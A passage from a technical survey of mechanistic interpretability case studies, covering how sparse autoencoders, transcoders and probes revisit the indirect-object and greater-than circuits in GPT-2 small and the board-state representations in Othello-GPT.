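Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used the circuit as a test for SAEs. An SAE's features normally have no answer key, but here the earlier work suggested which variables the activations should contain. They described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object (IO), the repeated subject (S) and the order of the names (Pos). They then approximated each activation a on prompt p as

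a(p) ≈ ā + u_IO(p) + u_S(p) + u_Pos(p)

where ā is the average activation. The vector for "IO is Mary" is the average activation over prompts whose answer is Mary, minus ā, and the other vectors follow the same recipe. The researchers computed them from 20,000 prompts and checked them on another 5,000. This is a supervised feature dictionary, in which every feature has a known meaning.

They first tested approximation by replacing the activations of whole groups of heads with reconstructions of those activations. The supervised dictionaries preserved the behaviour, and removing the reconstructed part destroyed it. SAEs trained on prompts from the task came within 20% of the full effect, measured against mean ablation, at almost every location with fewer than 25 active features. SAEs trained on ordinary web text did worse.

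The test of control was more demanding. To change Mary to Anna, a researcher subtracts the vector for Mary and adds the one for Anna. The edit succeeds if the model then makes the same prediction as it does with a real activation from a prompt about Anna. SAE edits were similarly limited to two features, one to remove and one to add. Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Without this check, an SAE with a separate feature for every combination of IO, S and Pos could pass by overwriting the whole activation.

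Plain SAEs trained on the task were much worse than the supervised dictionaries. Newer designs were competitive, especially one limited to three active features at a time, the number the supervised dictionaries use. With SAEs trained on web text, changing even 32 features sometimes did not have the intended effect.

For interpretability, they compared the prompts that activate a feature with those that a proposed label covers, using the F1 score:

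F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of activating prompts that fit the label, and R is the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature. Many SAE features scored above 0.8, so both shares were at least two thirds for those features. Their labels also matched the roles of the heads. Duplicate-token heads had features for the repeated name, induction heads had features for the order of the names, and name movers had features for the name to output.

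But the SAEs could also miss a variable that the model uses. The queries of head 10.0 represent both IO and S, and ablating either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs found features for up to 85% of IO names but at most 10% of S names. The S vectors are slightly shorter, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank the IO vectors, more S features appeared. The same SAEs split Pos, which has only two values, into ten or more features that fired on different prompts for no apparent reason. An SAE's list of features is therefore an unreliable guide to the number of variables in a circuit, much as it was to the number of curve detectors.

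The supervised dictionaries also showed that the name movers select names in at least two ways. Splitting the attention scores into pairs of features showed the expected effects of S and Pos, but in head 10.0 the IO features of the query and the key also lowered attention to Mary. This head seems to receive Mary's name from heads 9.6 and 9.9 in the previous layer. It then lowers attention to both names and uses position to choose between them. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 showed no such effect.

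These tests support the choice of variables, since an alternative set, based on the first, second and third names in the text, gave poor approximations. But they can't show what Pos means. All of the team's templates join the two names with "and", so the average for "John came second" and the average for "John came after 'and'" are taken over the same prompts and give identical vectors.

### Before or after "and"

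Kissane and colleagues studied the circuit with the attention-output SAEs that had separated the two induction heads in layer 5. They checked whether these SAEs preserved the behaviour by replacing the attention output of one layer at a time with its reconstruction. The logit difference stayed close to normal in layers 1 to 6 but fell noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. It rose in layers 9 to 11, but the model's overall predictions changed so much that the researchers took this as damage too, perhaps because the SAEs lacked features for the negative name movers. They could therefore study the induction heads' output in detail, but not a complete circuit made of SAE features.

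Hundreds of layer 5 features fired at the second "John" on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when ablated individually. All three fired on repeated words. Two fired if the word had first appeared before "and", and they mattered on John-first prompts. The third fired if the word had first appeared after "and", and it mattered on Mary-first prompts. Path patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads identified the same three features. This suggested that the position signal records whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and".

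Kissane and colleagues tested this without the SAEs. They took the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" from an altered prompt and patched them into the original. One altered prompt had new names, plus filler text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. Another changed only "and" to "alongside". The table compares these tests with earlier ones by Wang and colleagues, who patched the S-inhibition heads instead. The percentages run from 0 for zero ablation to 100 for no change.

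| Altered prompt | Distance between the Johns | Order of names | Side of "and" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer opening | same | same | same | 3.57 (normally 3.56) |
| Mary and first John swapped | changed | changed | changed | −0.99 (normally 3.55) |
| New names and filler | changed | same | same | 93% kept |
| "and" becomes "alongside" | same | same | no "and" | 43% kept |

The filler test is strong evidence against the signal encoding distance. It preserves both the order of the names and which side of "and" each is on, so it doesn't distinguish between those two explanations. Only the "alongside" test does, because changing the word between the names should have made little difference if the signal encoded their order.

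Kissane and colleagues conclude that the signal depends only on whether a name comes before or after "and", but this claim is a little stronger than their results support. Other replacements for "and" kept between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus") of the logit difference. The result for "plus" suggests that the model responds to joined pairs more generally, and a related feature in layer 3 also responds to "or". Some of the remaining difference may come from the order of the names.

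A better test would use a prompt such as "The dog and John met Mary at the store. John gave a drink to". John is the first name here but follows "and". Patching from this prompt into a John-first prompt should change little if the signal encodes the order of the names, but should push the model towards "John" if it encodes which name follows "and".

### When inhibition is attraction

The SAE features also changed the account of the S-inhibition heads. Kissane and colleagues followed one path, from the attention output of layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9. They used head 8.6's own weights for the middle step, so they didn't need the unreliable SAEs for layers 7 and 8. Then they split 9.9's attention score for the second name into contributions from pairs of query and key features.

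The signal lowered the score of the name after "and" on Mary-first prompts, where that name is John, and raised it on John-first prompts, where it is Mary. So head 8.6 sometimes promotes the right name instead of inhibiting the wrong one. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in the scores across 100 prompts, and terms involving SAE errors explained about 15%.

The original experiments could not have distinguished these cases, because they measured attention after the softmax. If the two names start with equal scores, either raising Mary's score by 2 or lowering John's by 2 gives Mary e² (about 7.4) times as much attention as John. The label "S-inhibition" described the outcome correctly but was too specific about how the heads produce it.

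Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about John-first prompts without using SAEs. Their method, ACC++, splits a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, so that the attention score becomes

score = Σ_k σ_k (x_q · u_k)(v_k · x_k′)

where x_q and x_k′ are the residual streams at the query and key positions, u_k and v_k are the paired directions, and σ_k is the strength of the pair. A candidate signal is the part of one earlier component's output that lies along one of these directions. The method ranks the candidates by their effect on attention after the softmax and removes them in order until the head no longer attends to the chosen token. Repeating this for earlier heads produces a circuit for a single prompt. In GPT-2 small, these circuits had an average of 85 nodes and 154 edges.

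The circuits fell into two clusters, Mary-first and John-first, and the wording of the 15 templates hardly mattered. The clusters shared many signals, and head 9.9 appeared in both, but the signals it received at the final "to" pointed in partly opposite directions in the two clusters. In the typical John-first circuit, four heads marked the correct name with a feature labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 wrote the same feature at the final "to", which drew 9.9's attention to that name. This is close to the attraction that Kissane and colleagues found along the same path. The labels for Mary-first prompts, such as "structural or sequence-completing token", are too vague to compare with the earlier result.

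A language model wrote these labels after reading passages from general text in which the signal was strong. This reduces the risk that researchers who knew about the "and" finding read it into the new signals. But by the team's statistical test, only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a label that fitted their strongest contexts better than random contexts. "Second item in a parallel pair" would also explain why "plus" works better than "including". But Franco and colleagues used the same two orders of names, so we can't tell from their traces whether what matters is being second or coming after "and".

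### Why the heads survived the correction

Patching can show which heads carry a signal, but not whether that signal represents distance, order or which side of "and" a name is on. Telling these apart requires prompts on which the three possibilities would produce different results, and the original templates included none. That is how the 2022 study could identify the right heads but guess wrong about the information they pass on.

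The pattern of causal relations between heads is the best-preserved part of the account. Early heads detect the repeated name, and the S-inhibition heads carry a signal about it to the final position, where it directs the name movers. The task doesn't require this arrangement, so its presence in GPT-2 small is a finding about that model. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a model with one layer and two heads that solves a symbolic version of the task perfectly. One head attends to both names in the opening clause, and the other attends to the subject of the main clause and the name that isn't repeated. With only one layer, no head can direct a later one.

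The roles have survived less completely. The induction heads still pass on information about where the repeated name first appeared, but they respond to its relation to "and" rather than to the distance between the two Johns. Adding words between the Johns leaves the signal unchanged, while replacing "and" removes it, which is the opposite of what the distance account predicts.

Components can also stay the same while the signals between them change. Franco and colleagues traced the task in mGPT, a multilingual model, with prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model reused heads across the languages, but some of the signals were specific to one language, which a comparison of heads alone would have missed. Differences between the circuits had a correlation of 0.83 with a measure of syntactic distance between the languages, though this is weak evidence because four languages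 give only six pairs.

One task in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, is to locate a position variable and a token variable in the four S-inhibition heads. If the benchmark's prompts always join the names with "and", a method could locate the position variable perfectly without showing whether that variable represents the order of the names or which side of "and" a name is on.

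## The greater-than circuit: from MLP neurons to transcoders

In the greater-than task, a language model is given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should favour end years above 32. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) traced how GPT-2 small does this. The task depends more heavily on MLP layers than the known part of the indirect object circuit does, so it is a better test of methods for studying those layers.

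GPT-2 splits most such years into two tokens, here "17" and "32", so it only has to predict a two-digit number. Hanna and colleagues varied the noun, the century and the start year, and measured success in two ways:

probability difference = Σ_{y>s} p(y) − Σ_{y≤s} p(y)

cutoff sharpness = p(s+1) − p(s−1)

Here s is the two-digit start year and p(y) is the probability of end year y. A model that always answered 99 would get a perfect probability difference, but its cutoff sharpness would be zero for nearly every start year. Over 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Its probabilities fall again 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because few wars or pilgrimages in its training data lasted longer.

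### Four MLP layers and seven heads

Hanna and colleagues used path patching, with altered prompts in which the start year always ended in 01. A component that receives 01 should promote every later year, including wrong answers such as 20. They worked backwards from the output and identified a circuit of the model's last four MLP layers (8 to 11) and seven attention heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1). When only this circuit received the real start year, the probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When the circuit received 01 and the rest of the model received the real year, the difference fell to −36.6%.

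The heads attend from the final position to the start year. The team multiplied the heads' outputs by the matrix that produces the logits and found that they strongly promote the start year itself. MLPs 9 and 10 then promote the years above it. MLP 11 promotes roughly the next 50 years, which limits the length of the event. MLP 8 works mainly through the later layers.

Hanna and colleagues also found that the relevant heads' outputs arrange the start years in numerical order. This order may matter less for comparing numbers than it appears to, because removing the dimensions that carry it changed performance little. Even removing all the start-year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the probability difference only to 64.7%.

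### Why no single neuron compares two years

MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, and patching most of them individually had almost no effect. Even the most important ones do not compute greater-than on their own. Neuron i contributes to the score of end year y by

a_i(s) · w_i(y)

where a_i(s) is its activation for start year s, and w_i(y) is the fixed effect of its output weights on y. A different start year can make this effect stronger or weaker but cannot change which years it favours most, whereas greater-than requires a different cutoff for every start year.

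Several neurons added together can produce a cutoff that changes with the start year. Suppose one neuron fires for start years in the 20s and promotes years above 30, while another fires for the 50s and promotes years above 60. Each helps only in its own range, but enough of them together approximate greater-than. In MLP 10, the ten most important neurons added up to a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 to a sharper one. Some of these neurons hardly depend on the start year. The fourth most important, for example, always promotes later years.

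The circuit also works outside the original sentence. With only the circuit's paths kept, GPT-2 retained 98.8% of its performance on prompts of the form "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on prompts about price ranges. But the model also uses the circuit when it shouldn't. When the prompt says the war "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 still predicts a later year. Hanna and colleagues therefore place the mechanism somewhere between a memorised table and a general ability to compare numbers.

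### Transcoder features for ranges of years

Dunefsky and colleagues re-examined the task with transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLP layers. On a single prompt, the most important paths ran through head 9.1 to features in the MLP 10 transcoder, matching the earlier circuit. They then ran 100 prompts with start years from 00 to 99 and selected the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most.

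Each of the three most variable features responds to a range of start years, promotes the end years that follow and suppresses those that come before. The MLP neurons perform the same role when their outputs are summed, but the features are easier to interpret.

Dunefsky and colleagues found further evidence in the model's weights by examining the fixed connections from early features through head 9.1's OV circuit to the MLP 10 features. Features for two-digit numbers had some of the strongest connections, even though only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The researchers used prompts to choose which MLP 10 features to examine, but that choice did not guarantee strong connections to number features through head 9.1.

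Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoder features with MLP neurons by keeping the k units that varied most and setting the rest of the layer to zero. The transcoder outperformed the neurons when k was below 24. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, though never all of it, and many more neurons were needed to reach the same level.

Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. The researchers suggest this might be because the feature promotes all end years about equally. But a perfectly even boost could not directly lower the probability difference, because it would leave the relative probabilities of the years unchanged and only take probability from other tokens. The feature may instead lower performance through MLP 11 or the normalisation step before the logits.

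The comparison probably exaggerates the transcoder's advantage. Zeroing thousands of neurons also removes their average output, while a transcoder can store much of that average in its constant term. How much a neuron varies is also an imperfect guide to its importance, which Hanna and colleagues had measured directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

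Some transcoder features may simply be neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many features whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron. In late layers of the Gemma models, these features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. In most settings, they also made up the majority of features that reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random seed.

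The tests did not include GPT-2 small, but the same check would be easy to run on it. If the weights of the year-range features match those of the most important MLP 10 neurons, both the components and their role have survived the change of method. If they don't match, only the role has survived, and the two methods divide the layer into different components.

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) also studied this task, using units taken from the weights. It split GPT-2 small's weight matrices into perpendicular directions and learned which ones to keep. With over 95% of the directions removed, the output distribution stayed fairly close to the original, but the exact-match score was only 0.33, compared with 0.77 on the indirect-object task. The low score may not be a serious failure, because dozens of end years can be correct and a small disturbance can change which one ranks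 first. The probability difference would be a better test.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) factorised the MLP output matrices into units with few connections and ranked the units by their effect on the task. They labelled six of the top units using unrelated text, which makes it harder to read the expected answer into the labels. Four of the six seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements. But a unit can respond to numbers without promoting larger ones, so the labels support only the looser claim that these units are involved with numbers.

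### Circuit tracing on the same task

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* also uses the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder and built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". From the features with the most influence on the ten likeliest end years, the researchers picked out some that were especially clear or interesting. They then measured how these features affected every end year across about 100 start years:

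| Feature | Start years that activate it | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | nearly all, with little variation | above 12, especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | around 11 |
| 402486 | below 27 | low years |
| 399423 | odd years | even years |
| 475549 | mainly years ending in 1 | years ending in 2 |

The graph broadly matched the earlier account. Many features led from the token "11" to the final position, where features in later layers promoted larger numbers. Feature 425104 had the greatest influence on the answer "18". In ordinary text it fires on later years in passages full of dates, including one written in Roman numerals.

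Goodfire also noted that its charts of start years against end years had the same columnar structure as those for the neurons. As explained above, any unit with a fixed effect on the output produces such columns, whatever circuit it belongs to, so the similarity is not evidence that the two methods found the same mechanism.

Goodfire was puzzled that its top features depended so little on the start year. One of them could promote 62 even after a start year of 90. The fourth most important neuron in MLP 10 behaves in much the same way, so the features and neurons differ less in this respect than they seem to. The very narrow features differ more clearly. Feature 349410 affects the answer only when the start year is 11, so it looks more like an entry in a lookup table than the neurons do.

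Goodfire did not identify the heads that carry the start year, which were also part of the earlier circuit, or test whether its features add up to greater-than. It is also hard to tell from its results what each MLP layer contributes. Feature 425104 is in layer 8, where Hanna and colleagues had found little direct effect on the output. However, Goodfire added together everything a feature writes, including to later layers, so a feature's layer doesn't show which MLP is responsible for its effect.

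Shabalin and Piotrowski give a reason to be cautious about such features. They found that in cross-layer transcoders for two other models, the features that wrote most across layers were the least similar to neurons. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not reflect the original model's computation. If the same holds for GPT-2 small, the earlier account is the better guide to what each layer does.

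The most surprising additions were the features for even numbers, multiples of five and particular final digits. Hanna and colleagues could easily have missed these because the probability difference adds up the probabilities of all the correct years, so moving probability from 13 to 14 after a start year of 11 leaves it unchanged. Goodfire selected features for their influence on individual answers such as 20, so it could find features that help choose among the correct years. They are compatible with the original circuit, which explained only how the model separates correct years from incorrect ones.

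More speculatively, Goodfire suggests that the even-number feature represents opposition in general, because it also fires before the second half of contrasting pairs, as in "pros and cons". Feature 402486, which promotes low years, seems to work against the task, but it might help keep the end year close to an early start year, as MLP 11 does. Changing these features in the original model would help test both ideas.

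### Testing a method or confirming a mechanism

If a new method finds nothing in an unfamiliar network, researchers can't tell whether the mechanism is absent or the method has missed it. A known circuit gives them something to compare the result with. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses the greater-than task for this reason, to test whether its method can reproduce earlier circuits. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) treats the 2023 circuit as the ground truth.

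The list of heads used to score a circuit discovery method can contain errors. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) compares its results with a list of eight heads, including head 6.1, which is not among the seven that Hanna and colleagues describe adding to their circuit. If head 6.1 doesn't belong on the list, a method will score lower for correctly leaving it out.

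Using the circuit to check a method also limits what a match can show about the circuit. If researchers would have blamed the method for a mismatch, the comparison could not have led them to doubt the circuit. A match still makes it more likely that both are right, but how much more depends on how likely a match would have been if the circuit were wrong.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that researchers who didn't know the expected answer would report a greater-than circuit 80% of the time if it existed and 5% of the time if it didn't. Their report would multiply the odds that the circuit exists by 16. If knowing the answer raised these figures to 90% and 40%, the same report would multiply the odds by only 2.25. Both transcoder teams knew what they were looking for. Dunefsky and colleagues focused on MLP 10 and head 9.1, and Goodfire hand-picked features that seemed relevant.

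Dunefsky and colleagues used a stricter procedure elsewhere in their paper. In nine blind case studies, they chose a random transcoder feature from GPT-2 small and tried to work out what it detected without seeing the text that activated it. One feature's connections pointed to semicolons preceded by years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it detected semicolons in academic citations, and the hidden text confirmed this. Many early features represent single tokens and can therefore reveal much of the hidden text, so in six of the studies the researchers were not allowed to see which early features were active.

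A similar test of greater-than would give researchers the MLP 10 features that vary most across a set of prompts, without showing them the prompts or naming the task. If they concluded from the weights that these features respond to ranges of numbers and promote larger numbers, they would have rediscovered a central part of the 2023 account.

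## Othello-GPT: from board-state probes to dictionary features

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that continues games of the board game Othello. In the earlier cases, researchers mostly found a component and then worked out its role. Here they started with a variable they thought the model would need, the state of the board, and trained probes to look for it. Training SAEs on the same activations later produced a different description of them, which nobody has fully reconciled with the probe results.

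### A model that sees only moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the enclosed discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on discs several squares away, which may have changed colour many times.

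In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream on 20 million Othello games. Each token names a square, and the model was not given the board or the rules. The games consist of random legal moves, so there is no strategy to learn. The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check for memorisation, the team trained another copy after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on games it had not seen was still only 0.02%.

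The model might compute the board state and derive the legal moves from it, or it might rely on a long list of correlations between moves. Which one it does matters beyond board games, because researchers disagree about whether a network can learn anything about the process that produces its data by predicting the next token.

The papers also use different standards for success. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes Li and colleagues' standard as a simple, interpretable and controllable mapping from activations to the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses a looser working definition, in which a world model is any internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state. Under this definition, the board can be spread over hundreds of features as long as it can be reconstructed from them.

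### Probes for black and white

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The lowest error rate at any layer was 20.4%, compared with 26.7% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model. The linear probes seem to have learned little about colour. About 53% of the squares in the data were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would misclassify about half of the remaining 47%, or 23.5% of all squares.

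Probes with a hidden layer did far better. Their error rate fell to 1.7% at the model's seventh layer, while the same kind of probe was wrong at least 25% of the time on the untrained copy. The probes' extra power can't explain the low error rate on its own, so training must have made the board easier to recover.

To find out whether the model used this information, the team edited it. They chose a square, decided what it should contain, and adjusted the activation x by gradient descent until the probe reported the altered board B′:

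x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

In this formula, p is the probe, L measures its disagreement with B′, and α sets the size of each step. Later layers also use unedited activations from earlier positions, so the team repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards. They then compared the model's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal predictions and missed legal moves as errors. Over 1,000 boards that could occur in a real game, the edited model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Over 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

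The impossible boards are stronger evidence, because the model can't have learned specific responses to positions that never occur. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) also found that several editing methods worked about equally well on possible and impossible boards in standard Othello. In a variant of the game without flipping, one method failed to change single discs until the researchers fitted it to a single time step. So an edit can fail because of how researchers built it, even when the model represents the variable.

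### "Mine" and "yours"

Less than a year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned the finding that only non-linear probes worked. Linear probes worked on the same model when they classified discs as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white.

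| Probe | Labels | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

The labels matter so much because colour is a product of two other variables. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours". With black as +1 and white as −1, the colour of a disc is

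c = t · m

Let t be whose turn it is and m be whether a piece belongs to the player to move, each coded as +1 or −1 so that their product gives the piece's colour. Even if the model represents both t and m as directions in the residual stream, no weighted sum of them equals their product, so computing it takes a probe with a hidden layer. Li and colleagues were right that black and white required a non-linear probe, but only because they labelled pieces by colour instead of by whether they belonged to the player to move.

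Editing also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, slightly fewer than the 0.12 they reported for the gradient method. Removing a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without an edit.

Linear directions also make it possible to trace where some of the board information comes from. Once a square has been played, it is never empty again, so the model only has to check whether its token has appeared. Heads in the first attention layer copy this information forward. Their output for a played square points almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction (average cosine similarity −0.86). The probe's accuracy in telling empty from occupied squares rose from 76.8% before that attention layer to 98.9% after it. Some heads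 attend only to every second move, and so to one player's moves, which fits a representation based on whose turn it is.

Ownership is harder to track than occupancy because moves flip discs. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tested whether the probe's reading follows the flipping rule. They compared two legal moves from the same position, one that flipped exactly one disc and another that left that disc unchanged. The probe's score for "mine" against "yours" on that disc differed by about 14 logits between the two moves. Everything before the move was identical, so the probe can't have been relying on general features of the position.

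The probe directions also have a structure that 64 separate classifiers conceal. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, rebuilt them from one vector for each square, one for each state and a shared rule for combining the two. In the notation of Cao and colleagues, who trained a probe of the same kind, the score for square s in state c is

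score(s, c) = r_sᵀ M(x) f_c

where r_s is the vector for the square, f_c the vector for the state, and M(x) a matrix computed linearly from the activation. Their version reached 99.20% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 99.37% for separate linear probes with 98,304. The 192 board directions (64 squares times three states) are therefore related to one another. Lee and colleagues suggest that such directions may be projections of a richer representation.

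### Looking for the squares with a dictionary

Unlike a probe, which is trained on board-state labels, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained only on the model's activations. If the model stores the board as directions, one might expect an SAE to find a feature for each combination of square and state.

In a discouraging early attempt in 2024, researchers trained their own Othello model and found that linear probes could detect 180 of the 192 combinations well. By the same criterion, only nine of the 1,024 features in their layer 6 SAE detected any combination, and all nine detected empty squares. Using an earlier layer and giving the encoder and decoder separate weights raised the number to 33. Their model predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time, so it was a much weaker player than the original, but others reported similar results on the original model. Empty squares were the easiest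 target because, as Nanda and colleagues had found, the model only has to check which tokens have appeared.

In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on the output of every attention and MLP layer instead of on the residual stream, which showed what each layer added. The first layer had features for the current move, some of which also specified a direction of capture, such as a move at a-4 that flipped the disc above. Features for who owned a square, such as "e-2 is own piece", appeared in the next layers. The attention part of layer 5 had many features for empty squares, and its MLP had features for legal moves, each of which directly raised the score of that move's token.

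He and colleagues report that dictionary learning found every type of feature known from earlier work. This is compatible with the count of nine, because finding some features of a type is much easier than finding one for every square. Their results also suggest that the choice of layer matters. By layer 6, the layer used in the early attempt, the model has already computed many legal moves, and an SAE trained there may use its features to represent those moves.

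A dictionary can also contain variables that nobody thought to probe for. In *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), Du, Hong and Imran studied tile colour with linear probes and tile stability with SAEs. A disc is stable if the opponent can no longer flip it. Neither Li nor Nanda had used stability as a label, so a comparison based only on their labels would not count it among the features the SAE found.

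### Coverage and reconstruction

Counting features that pass a threshold is a poor way to measure how much of the board a dictionary contains. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) proposed two better measures and trained more than 500 SAEs each for Othello and chess. The chess model had the same architecture as Othello-GPT and learned from 16 million human games.

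Both measures use the F1 score, introduced earlier for the name-selection circuit, which combines precision and recall. Coverage takes each board property g, such as "C4 is mine", and finds the single feature that detects it best:

coverage = average over g of the highest F1(feature i above threshold t, g)

Here i ranges over the features and t over a set of activation thresholds. Reconstruction uses all the features together. For each feature, the researchers used 1,000 games to list the properties that were present at least 95% of the time when the feature was active. They then rebuilt the boards of another 1,000 games by marking a property as present whenever any feature with that property on its list was active, and computed the F1 score of the rebuilt boards.

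Coverage and reconstruction can differ. For example, if C4 is "mine" in 1,000 positions, and four features each fire in a different 250 of these and nowhere else, each feature has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.25, so its F1 score is 0.4. Coverage for this property is then 0.4, but reconstruction is 1 because the four features together identify all 1,000 positions.

The best SAEs show the same pattern:

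| Source of the features | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Karvonen and colleagues explain that many features respond to a configuration of several squares. When such a feature is active, it reliably indicates what is on each of those squares, but it is inactive in most of the positions where any one of them has the same contents. The board can therefore be decoded almost completely from the dictionary's features together, even though a single feature seldom isolates one square.

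The coverage gap may be smaller than it looks. Cao and colleagues point out that the evaluation code ignores empty squares but still divides by all 192 combinations, which limits Othello coverage to 128/192, or 0.667. If the published 0.52 came from the same calculation, it is 78% of the maximum. The probe's 0.99 exceeds that limit, so it can't have come from this calculation, and the two numbers may not be directly comparable.

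The untrained models are an important control because some properties are obvious from the moves. In chess, an SAE on an untrained model scored 0.95 for reconstructing whether the player to move still had a queen, compared with 0.97 for the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded pieces on their starting squares. Including them would have raised the score of an SAE on the chess model's first layer from 0.01 to 0.52, although that layer contains very little information about the board.

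When researchers applied the same measures directly to MLP neurons, the Othello model's neurons did surprisingly well, although the SAEs still reconstructed the board better. These neurons therefore already represent some board information in a readable form.

How well an SAE recovers the board also depends heavily on its design. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs at layer 5, each with 8,192 features and a similar number active at a time. The designs' reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Researchers who tested only the worst design might have concluded that dictionaries fail to capture half the board.

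Karvonen and colleagues noticed that interpretable features usually describe the board relative to the player whose turn it is, as Nanda's probes do. This is useful support because the SAEs learned without those labels. The scores in the table can't add to it, because the researchers took activations only from points just before white's move, where "mine" and "white" mean the same thing.

### Many small rules

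In 2024, Lin and colleagues studied how Othello-GPT computes the board and the legal moves, and described it as having learned a "bag of heuristics". For example, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in layer 1 marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This only approximates the rule of the game, since B4 and C4 might already have belonged to that player, or D4 might not. Other neurons have to correct the result in such cases.

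In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree for each MLP neuron to predict its activation from the board, the last move and the discs that move flipped. Each tree was at most four decisions deep. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule in these trees describes a line of discs that makes one particular move legal.

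They then tested the rules by ablation. For each square, they chose two patterns of discs that would make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and another along a row, and removed the neurons whose rules matched the first. Outside the central 4×4 squares, the move's probability fell by 0.062 when the first pattern made it legal and by 0.031 when the second did. It fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases for the first pattern and 0.76% for the second. The neurons are clearly specialised, but removing them rarely eliminated the move's probability, so the model must have other ways to identify the move as legal.

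Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, used decision trees in a similar way on SAE and transcoder features from a model of 6×6 Othello. For 58.1% of transcoder features in the first layer but only 1.8% in the last, trees predicted almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99) when the feature was active. For SAE features, the share fell from 35.8% to 6.8%. Zhang argues that the dictionaries can't have caused this drop, because the model remained over 99% accurate with them in place. But Zhang trained the dictionaries to preserve the model's predictions, and a dictionary could do that while changing how the model arrives at those predictions.

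Zhang's trees fit dictionary features better than the trees of Singh and colleagues fit neurons, and Zhang also suggests that superposition explains the difference. The two results are hard to compare because the models were different, and because Singh's main measure used exact activation values while Zhang's used only whether a feature was on or off.

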